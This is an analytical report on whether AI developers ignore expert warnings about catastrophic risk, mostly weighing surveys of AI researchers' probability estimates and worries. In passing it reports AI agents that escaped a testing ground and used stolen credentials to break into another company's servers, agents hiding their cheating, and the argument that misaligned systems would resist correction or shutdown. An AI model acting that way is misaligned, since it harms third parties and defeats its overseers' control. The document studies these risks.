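# Do AI developers ignore expert warnings? The evidence on expert agreement about AI risk and on how companies respond

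## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Critics of the AI industry charge that its leading companies keep building systems that experts have warned are dangerous. These companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The charge has two factual parts: that experts broadly agree on the danger, and that the developers know this and carry on regardless.

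In November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, took the charge to court in San Francisco. They sued all five companies and asked a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, on AI's potential to destroy civilization. It is common to use the companies' own admissions this way, in place of proof that experts agree, but expert agreement is a separate matter and harder to establish.

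### The risks at issue

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. An existential catastrophe could also happen without any deaths, if everyone lived but no human decision ever mattered again. AI researchers informally use "p(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

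In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, warned the UN Security Council of three threats from AI: misuse, for example by terrorists; the concentration of power; and loss of control (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Unlike misuse, which requires a malicious person and an obedient system, loss of control requires a system that does not obey. A newcomer may reasonably wonder why anyone expects such a system.

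The argument starts from the fact that developers train a model on examples and rewards until its behavior looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line. That behavior may come from something other than the intended goal. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on oversight, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as quoted by Nolan in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). The next step in the argument is that a system will usually get further toward any goal if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction.

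Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, set out the remaining step, which concerns speed, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton argues that the companies are racing to automate AI research, using AI to develop better AI, and that progress could then go from fast to uncontrollable. In Benton's view, people might soon live alongside agents that are smarter than any human, with their own aims and abilities that nobody can effectively limit.

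The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, because they needed information for a task (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). This is good evidence that agents will pursue an assigned task by means nobody approved, but much weaker evidence for lasting loss of control. People discovered the break-in, and after it and a similar episode at Anthropic, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

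The worry is older than the AI industry. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs a still better one. All three were reasoning about machines that did not exist, so they could not identify faults in a later company's product.

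### The charge and one company's reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a standard AI textbook, made the best-known version of the charge at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He directed it first at governments, telling the news agency AFP that they were allowing private companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He said that the heads of the companies understand the dangers. He also believes that each of them "wants to disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, 2026).

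Bengio accepts that the pressures are real but rejects them as an excuse. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said at the Security Council. Two weeks later, in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speak often about the risk but "have not done enough to address it". Russell and Bengio therefore agree about what the developers know but disagree about whether a single company is free to act on it. How much of the blame belongs to the companies depends on the answer.

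David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's transparency work, resigned from its safety team and wrote that the company was failing to take the care it needed to as it sprinted from one launch to the next. In October 2026, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The spokesperson added that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

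Costly actions backed that answer. Constantin notes that OpenAI had just shelved the launch of a model that failed its own safety tests. Claims Journal reported that after Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a spokesperson said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. A company that simply ignored warnings would have done neither. Still, the reply defends OpenAI's precautions without denying the danger, and Bengio says Altman and Amodei gave speeches at the Security Council very similar to his own.

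### Five claims inside the charge

The full charge combines five claims. Any one of them can be true while another is false, and they require different evidence.

1. Experts warned of the danger.
2. Experts widely share the warning.
3. The warning concerned a particular design or practice.
4. The developer knew of the warning.
5. The developer went ahead without an adequate response.

Letters, speeches and papers show that some experts have warned about AI risk. Finding out whether other experts agree takes surveys, or some other way of hearing from people who did not volunteer an opinion, because a hundred experts could publish warnings while ten thousand other researchers think they are wrong.

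The warning must concern a particular design or practice because a very general one gives a developer little to comply with. The 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war did not name a product or method. By contrast, if experts warned against, say, giving agents open internet access during security tests, anyone could check afterwards whether a company had done it. Critics can fairly reply that if the warning is that nobody should build systems smarter than people before knowing how to control them, then building them is the practice, and developers are plainly doing it. That reply works only for experts who did say not to build such systems, and many who call AI risky have not said that.

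Evidence that AI developers know about the warnings is unusually direct, because some of it comes from inside the industry. "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction," Marks wrote in September 2026, in a personal capacity, in a post quoted by Nolan. Skeptics reply that talk of extinction helps to make the products seem all-powerful. Huamani records this suspicion, and Bengio told the Security Council that he understood it. It has some force against a chief executive on a stage, but less against a researcher who resigns over the risk. To establish knowledge, it is enough that developers received the warnings, which nobody disputes, even if they don't sincerely believe them.

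Most of the real disagreement is over the word "adequate". A paused training run is a substantial response compared with doing nothing, but it falls well short of what Bengio asked of the Security Council. He wants developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy, under licenses like those for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. The plaintiffs in San Francisco also point to other industries. No survey or document can settle which standard is right, but documents can show what a company did and when, and whether it kept its own promises.

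### Who counts as an expert

No profession has the risk of AI catastrophe as its recognized subject, so anyone who reports what "experts" think has already chosen a group.

The broadest choice of experts is people who publish in machine learning. There are thousands of them, they know how the systems work, and they did not enter the field because of its dangers. But most of them work on making models better at something, which does not train them to forecast how the models will affect the world. AI safety specialists have thought about that question for years, but it also drew them to the field, and people who think the danger is imaginary rarely make a career of studying it. If safety specialists report higher risks than machine-learning authors do, the difference may reflect what they have learned or what they believed before they started, and we cannot separate the two using the figures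 alone.

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, may have a discipline that both groups lack. But their record comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record on human extinction. Social scientists know how governments, markets and armies behave under pressure, which directly affects whether a dangerous system would end in disaster. Surveys of "AI experts" that draw their names from technical conferences leave social scientists out. Including them might change how the surveys rank the dangers as much as how large they estimate each danger to be, since many social scientists study discrimination, unemployment and concentrated power.

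The companies' employees see models before anyone else does, but they also hold shares in the companies, which one would expect to lower their estimates of the risk. Marks reported the reverse, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though this is his impression of his colleagues and not a measurement. Two estimates that Nolan cites together show how much the choice of group matters. The typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, while Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives more than 10 percent within a decade. A writer could present either figure as expert opinion, although the first is the median of a large group and the second is one well-informed person's estimate for a set period.

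### What experts would have to agree on

"Experts agree that AI is an existential risk" can mean they agree that the risk is not negligible, that catastrophe is likely, or that this is the most pressing problem AI brings. If every researcher in the world put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, they would all agree that the risk is not negligible and that catastrophe is unlikely. We still wouldn't know whether any of them thought extinction deserved more attention than misuse or mass unemployment, because that also depends on the size of the other problems and on whether anything can be done about each.

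Critics and companies both gain by switching between these meanings. Russell's comparison to roulette requires only that the risk be too large to impose on people who never consented. Bengio went further at the Security Council and called the dangers "real and imminent", though he added in the next sentence that the future "remains uncertain and debated". Developers cannot defend themselves by pointing out that most experts think catastrophe improbable, because regulators of dangerous industries act on chances far below 5 percent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and many such accidents would kill nobody. To support their charge against developers, critics may need only expert agreement that the risk is not negligible, provided that such agreement exists.

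The evidence of expert agreement about AI risk differs in kind from the evidence of agreement about climate change, which people often treat as the model of a scientific consensus. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts of papers about climate change and found none that rejected the view that human activity was warming the planet. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues reviewed 11,944 abstracts. About two thirds took no position on the cause, and 97 percent of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Both reviews covered published findings about warming that instruments had already recorded. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so there are no measurements of one to review. Researchers instead ask people to estimate its probability, and those estimates are judgments.

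A closer parallel within climate science is the forecast of how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius. Even that range rests on physics and on records of past climates, which have no counterpart for superhuman AI. Some of the AI evidence does resemble climate evidence, because reviewers can check logs to see whether agents have broken out of test environments and hidden their cheating. Expert agreement about those incidents would be agreement about past events, and would not by itself extend to a forecast of extinction.

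### Reading the survey figures

Since so much of the evidence consists of people's stated probabilities, a few terms from survey research matter a good deal.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If five researchers say 1, 2, 5, 10 and 82 percent, the median is 5 percent, and it would still be 5 percent if the highest answer were 12 percent instead of 82.

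The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, and is 20 percent in this example. A few very high answers can pull it far above what the typical person said. Both numbers are valid, but a reader who sees "experts say 20 percent" needs to know which one it is.

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its risks, or those who find the topic silly may be, so the results could overstate or understate concern. A low response rate makes this bias possible but does not prove that it occurred.

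A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by the wording of a question or the answer format. Someone asked to fill in a percentage will tend to write 1, 5 or 10, while the same person choosing from a list that goes down to one in a million may pick a much smaller number. The effect is strongest for rare events that nobody has experienced, where people have no settled number in mind beforehand.

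## Surveys that ask for the probability of catastrophe

The figures most often quoted as expert opinion on AI catastrophe come from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has put almost the same questions to published AI authors four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results seem to be unpublished. Grace described them as "coming soon" in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, and those words were still on the page in June 2026.

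Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) that more than half of the respondents to a newer survey of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The 2023 survey is still the main source for probabilities, since favoring a slowdown doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks a catastrophe is.

The survey is older than its 2025 publication date suggests. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the results as a preprint in January 2024, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the final version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in October 2025. The researchers surveyed gave their answers less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and well before AI agents broke into another company's servers.

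### Whom the surveys reached

Each survey went to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the previous year at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 (21 percent) responded. In 2022, they contacted a random half of the researchers who had recently published at the same conferences, because another team was surveying the other half, and 738 (17 percent) responded.

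The team added three more conferences and a journal for the 2023 survey. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 (15 percent) of the remaining 18,459 people answered. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same opinions as the full sample, so the added venues made little difference to the results.

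The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team first tried the survey on two small groups, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50. The survey took a typical respondent about 16 minutes.

### The questions and the answers

Respondents answered two types of question about extinction. For the first, they were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" without help. They then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

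The second question came later and had three versions, which the software assigned at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and concerned the same event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In one version, the cause was "future AI advances". In another, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first but added "within the next 100 years".

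| Question (October 2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

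People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. The two medians cannot both be good estimates, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. No individual was inconsistent, since each person saw only one version of the question. Naming a mechanism may make the disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have often found that people rate a detailed story as more likely than a vague one that includes it.

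There is a similar mismatch between the means, which were 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2 percent on the general extinction-or-disempowerment question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, quotes the second figure for comparison. About half of the survey's respondents answered both questions in one sitting, and one would expect the first to get the higher number, since respondents were told to assume very powerful AI when answering it. A likely explanation is that the first question has five boxes, and people who have to divide 100 points between flourishing, neutrality and ruin give fewer to ruin than people who fill in a single blank.

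The median probability that researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent, even as public alarm about AI took off. A belief that powerful AI was further off is unlikely to explain the fall, because over the same period researchers moved the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047.

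In 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from our inability to control AI. The claim came from the 2022 survey, in which only 162 people answered the question. That was a small sample for a claim about a whole profession, but the median was still 10 percent when 661 people answered in 2023. Harris and Raskin did misstate the event, because the question also covered disempowerment and they mentioned only extinction.

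### How a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent fit together

Suppose ten researchers answer the general question with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 80 percent. The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 161, so the mean is 16.1 percent, and the two highest answers account for 115 of those 161 points. These numbers are invented, but their median and mean are close to the survey's. Four of the ten researchers, or 40 percent, give an answer of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent of respondents in the survey.

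Headlines often blur what such a group believes. In "Experts say 5 percent", the figure summarizes the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction, not the share of experts who expect it. In the invented group, one person in ten expects extinction, meaning they think it more likely than not. If that person had said 40 instead of 80, nobody would expect it, the median would still be 5 and the mean would drop to 12.1. In a group of a hundred where five people are certain of extinction and the other ninety-five think it impossible, 5 percent of experts expect extinction, but the median is zero.

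The spread of answers shows how far experts agree better than the median or the mean does. In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, a risk that most industries would consider enormous, but only 38 percent gave them at least a 10 percent chance.

Campaigners sometimes overstate what the second figure shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, cites the 38 percent as evidence of a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. But 38 percent is a minority, and the other 62 percent gave a lower chance. The question also did not mention misalignment, so respondents could have counted other outcomes as "extremely bad", such as a dictator using obedient machines to rule forever. The 58 percent figure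 would have been better evidence for the proposal's claim.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The same survey asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Some of that 55 percent must also have put the chance of something like extinction at 5 percent or more. Those who gave these answers may have been thinking of the public's fears and not their colleagues', but the result fits poorly with the idea that AI researchers as a profession are warning of catastrophe.

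### Low response and self-selection

Critics most often object that 85 percent of the people contacted did not answer. In October 2025, Grace replied to the main criticisms in the AI Impacts FAQ, where she argues that a 15 percent response rate is normal for this type of survey. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, but suggested that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations should expect about 10 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited AI researchers by similar methods for a 2025 survey and got a 4 percent response rate.

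A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the probability of catastrophe below 5 percent, the share of researchers putting it at 5 percent or more would fall from 58 percent to about 9 percent. Nonrespondents are very unlikely to be that uniform, but showing that the sample is representative requires evidence about who answered.

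Only 1,321 of the 2,778 people surveyed answered the question about extinction, because the software sent the others to a different version. Some critics have wrongly concluded that half of the respondents refused to answer. Of those who started the survey, 95 percent finished it, and 90 percent of those who saw the most-skipped question answered it. Grace calculates that the overall medians would stay at 5 percent even in the worst case, in which the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried.

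To see how people who never started the survey might affect its results, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were about two thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but they are only around a tenth of the field, so this cannot change the overall results much. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to answer, and those who did answer gave higher risk estimates, which would make the published figures slightly too low.

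The largest gap was for people working in industry, who were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This gap matters more for the charge against developers, because the survey is better evidence about university researchers than about the people who build frontier models. Grace adds that the median answer among industry respondents was also at least 5 percent.

The best evidence against self-selection comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal", so the sample was not full of AI safety enthusiasts. Respondents who chose "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have taken the survey out of passion for the subject, and AI Impacts found that their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent.

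This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that the median of 5 percent comes from people who have discussed the topic a few times at most. They know a great deal about machine learning, but their answers to this question are first impressions. The answer also doesn't address the opposite kind of self-selection, in which researchers skip the survey because they think the subject is silly. Grace knows of a few such cases. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Two of the twelve who replied mentioned consequences they feared from this sort of research, though twelve people are too few to estimate how common that is.

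*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from a self-selected audience at the Harvard event. Before the speakers began, people answered an adapted version of the general question, and their mean was 50.5 percent. The comparison with the AI Impacts survey is rough, because they were not a sample of AI researchers, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. Still, if mostly enthusiasts had answered the AI Impacts survey, its median would probably have been well above 5 percent.

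### The organization and its wording

AI Impacts has a long-standing interest in existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which support much of the work in that field, paid for the survey. Critics suspect that this shaped the results. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder. She adds that much of the survey's funding, about $100,000, went to paying respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to then reintroduce bias to satisfy the donor.

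The group's openness is better evidence than an argument about its motives, which will not persuade anyone who already distrusts the group. The team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the anonymized data and the full list of questions, so critics can check the medians. In 2022 Grace also tried several combinations of logos on the invitation, including the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and found no systematic difference in response. She calls this an informal test because she was changing other things at the same time.

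Registration and open data do not correct for poorly chosen questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey, thought its wording was leading and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The first of the two questions might bother a skeptic. It asks respondents to assume a machine that beats people at everything, and gives them no way to register doubt that anyone will ever build one. Its only example of an extremely bad outcome is human extinction.

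Grace defends the questions on the grounds that the team tested them by having researchers think aloud as they answered, and that four different wordings all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. Half of the respondents also considered everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey first mentioned extinction. The agreement between wordings is evidence that small changes do not matter much. But all four wordings mention extinction and request a number, so comparing them cannot show how doing so affects the answers. Letting people name their own worries may produce very different results, as in a University College London survey where roughly 3 percent singled out existential risk. The two results are compatible, since someone can assign extinction a 5 percent probability and still worry more about other risks.

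Grace largely agrees with the critics that the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes the question broader than extinction. Nobody knows how respondents divided their 5 percent between the two. She sees some evidence that extinction is the smaller part, because several people wrote in other dangers and, in her experience, AI researchers tend to worry more about those. The January 2024 headlines announcing a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity therefore overstated the survey's findings.

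### Guesses without a risk model

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe lack the kind of evidence a nuclear engineer can use to estimate the chance of a core meltdown, such as failure rates for pumps and valves and a diagram of how the failures combine. People with proven forecasting records have also given much lower numbers. Grace and colleagues themselves note that subject experts often forecast badly, and that when answers range so widely, few can be close to the truth.

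The survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks, but the even-odds date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This gap shows that the researchers were not answering from a settled view of the future.

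Grace offers two reasons to listen anyway. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk. People used to say that none were, which, if true, would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. Second, governments cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on some view of its benefits and harms. The guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Grace does not claim that the numbers are reliable, and thinks they warrant more careful analysis before anyone acts on the exact figures.

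The first reason is stronger because it requires only that the answers be sincere, even if they are inaccurate. It also fits the charge against the developers, which depends on whether experts consider the danger more than negligible. A median of untrained guesses is weak evidence of how large the danger is. A company could therefore fairly refuse to treat 5 percent as an established hazard rate, but it would mislead the public if it said that researchers in its field see nothing to worry about.

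### Percentages and odds

Even that modest conclusion holds only if someone who writes "5" means something like one in twenty. An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute gives reason to doubt this. They asked two groups from the general public about extinction risk from AI. One group answered with a percentage, as is usual. The other first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The first group's median was several hundred thousand times the second's. For scale, 5 percent divided by 500,000 is one in ten million.

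The participants were college graduates from the general public, so AI researchers might not respond the same way. If they did, "experts say 5 percent" would reflect little more than the design of the answer box. The experiment also changed both the format and the examples at once, so the result does not show which caused the difference. A person who has just read about lightning may take it as a hint about how large an answer is expected.

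Grace doubts that the effect would carry over. She argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents wrote 10 or 50, and it is hard to believe that they also meant a tiny chance. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and even if it holds up, the answers in odds might not be more trustworthy. She adds that the researchers who have thought most about the subject, and so have probably met other examples of rare events, give similar or slightly higher numbers.

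The argument about whole numbers addresses the concern that respondents have a firm, tiny probability in mind and round it badly. It works less well against the more likely problem that they have no number in mind and make one up to fit the answer box. The last argument is weaker than it seems, because the people who keep thinking about the risk are the ones who find it plausible.

On the survey's question about extremely bad outcomes, 42 percent of respondents gave a probability below 5 percent, 20 percent gave between 5 and 10, and 38 percent gave 10 or more. If everyone in the lowest group and slightly more than two in five of the middle group really meant a tiny probability, the median would be tiny too. The answers of the 38 percent would not change, so the finding that a large minority sees a serious risk is more reliable than the median.

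Framing does affect AI researchers' answers. Respondents put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away when the survey gave a probability and asked for a year, and 34 years away when it gave a year and asked for a probability. Answers about tasks and answers about occupations differed by a factor of about four. These shifts are tiny next to a factor of several hundred thousand, but they aren't a comparable test, because none of those questions prompted respondents to consider answers near one in a million. AI Impacts could easily test this directly by asking a few hundred of its next respondents for odds, since it already assigns versions of its questions at random.

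## Surveys of what researchers worry about and want done

A researcher who answers "5 percent" when asked about the chance of extinction may rarely think about it otherwise. To learn what AI researchers do worry about, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of them an open-ended question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3 percent named existential risk.

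O'Donovan and colleagues chose this approach partly because they object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and leaves no room for people who see the risks differently. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team told a general audience that it valued the answers as a guide to how people close to the technology see its risks now, not as predictions.

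The objection is partly fair. The answers AI Impacts published vary widely, but each concerns an event the surveyors chose.

### Who answered

The UCL team gathered 43,325 papers posted to an online repository in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. It invited a random 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors to take the survey, sent two reminders, and offered no payment. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024.

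| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Completed it and had agreed on the consent form | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote something in reply to the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the number of people who started the survey. This rate is valid under the standard formula the paper cites, which counts partial responses, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share who finished. Grace's figure of 4 percent for the same survey matches the number of responses the team analyzed.

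With 3,718 answers, the random sampling error on a share of about 3 percent is only around 0.6 points either way. Nonresponse matters far more, since 96 percent of those surveyed didn't answer. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like to answer such questions probably don't represent the whole field. As with the AI Impacts survey, the bias could go in either direction.

UCL's sample is also broader than AI Impacts'. Any co-author of a paper in the four categories could receive an invitation, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of the respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 71 percent had doctorates. They worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25 percent), the United Kingdom (11 percent) and China (8 percent), although the survey was only in English.

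Universities and research organizations employed 77 percent of the respondents, and the other 23 percent worked in industry or government. The survey therefore covers the wider research community and provides little information about the staff of frontier developers in particular.

### What they wrote

The team first tried to sort the answers with software but found the output unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and coded all the answers by hand, giving each up to three categories. Some of the results are below.

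| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, cited by about 126 people, which is good evidence against the claim that AI researchers as a body see extinction as the most pressing problem. Disempowerment was a separate category, at 1.0 percent, and as many people worried that AI progress might stall.

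But no worry reached 11 percent. When answers are spread this widely, a small share does not mean that few people care. Bias got only 4.5 percent, even though it has its own conferences and a large research literature. In the title of its article for Responsible AI UK, the team asks whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers, "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the question could show only what each person put first.

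The 3 percent also depends on how the coders defined their categories. AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and in one version about losing control of AI. The UCL team put existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment into separate categories. Together these come to at most 8.4 percent, since some answers may have fallen into more than one category. That is close to the share for misinformation, but it may be slightly too high because the disempowerment category also included people who feared that automation would take away life's meaning.

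For a fair comparison, the categories about how people use AI should also be merged. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. That is about three times the share that concerned AI escaping people's control, even when that share is counted generously.

Some of those fears about use may be fears of catastrophe. The "malicious use" category includes both researchers worried about terrorists using AI to design a virus and those worried about more convincing email scams, and the published totals don't separate them. One respondent quoted in the paper was worried about criminals, armies and "profit-hungry corporations" and said explicitly that a rogue superintelligence was not the concern. Bengio's three threats (misuse, concentrated power and loss of control) all appear on UCL's list, though mostly in milder forms than he had in mind.

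In the same survey, 87 percent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, and 9 percent thought that the risks are greater. A company can fairly cite this against the claim that its own field regards AI as a mistake. But the result doesn't amount to 87 percent approval, because it includes people who think the benefits and risks are equal. It also doesn't show that companies are taking enough care, because people can think a technology's benefits exceed its risks and still want safeguards, as most do with aviation.

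### How "3 percent" and "5 percent" can both be true

The UCL and AI Impacts questions measure different things, so their results could be far apart even if the same 100 researchers answered both.

| Number of researchers | Probability each gives to extinction | What worries each of them most |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1% | Hype |
| 15 | 2% | Bias |
| 20 | 5% | Malicious use |
| 20 | 10% | Loss of jobs |
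| 15 | 20% | Misinformation |
| 3 | 50% | Extinction |

In the table, 42 researchers put the chance of extinction below 5 percent and another 20 put it at exactly 5, so the median is 5 percent. Only three name extinction as their greatest worry. A newspaper could truthfully report either that experts put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or that 97 percent of experts worry more about something else.

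The median probability and the share of researchers most worried about extinction can each change a lot without changing the other. If the 97 researchers who named other worries all changed their probability to zero, the median would fall to zero, but the share most worried about extinction would still be 3 percent. If they instead kept their original probabilities, but everyone who gave at least 10 percent decided that extinction was the greatest worry, the share would rise from 3 to 38 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent.

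The 3 percent figure counts only one answer per person, so it excludes anyone who would have put extinction second. It also excludes the 35 researchers in the table who see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction but wrote down something else. The median covers only the chance of extinction, not other harms, and doesn't measure how much attention people think extinction deserves. Nor does it show that three researchers think extinction is as likely as not.

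The table's fifth row may seem hard to believe, because people who really thought AI had a 20 percent chance of wiping everyone out would presumably worry about that more than about misinformation. They may have entered 20 percent only to fill a box. That suspicion is reasonable, and the UCL result strengthens it somewhat, since if researchers had thought it through and believed the chance of extinction was large, more than 3 percent of answers should reflect it.

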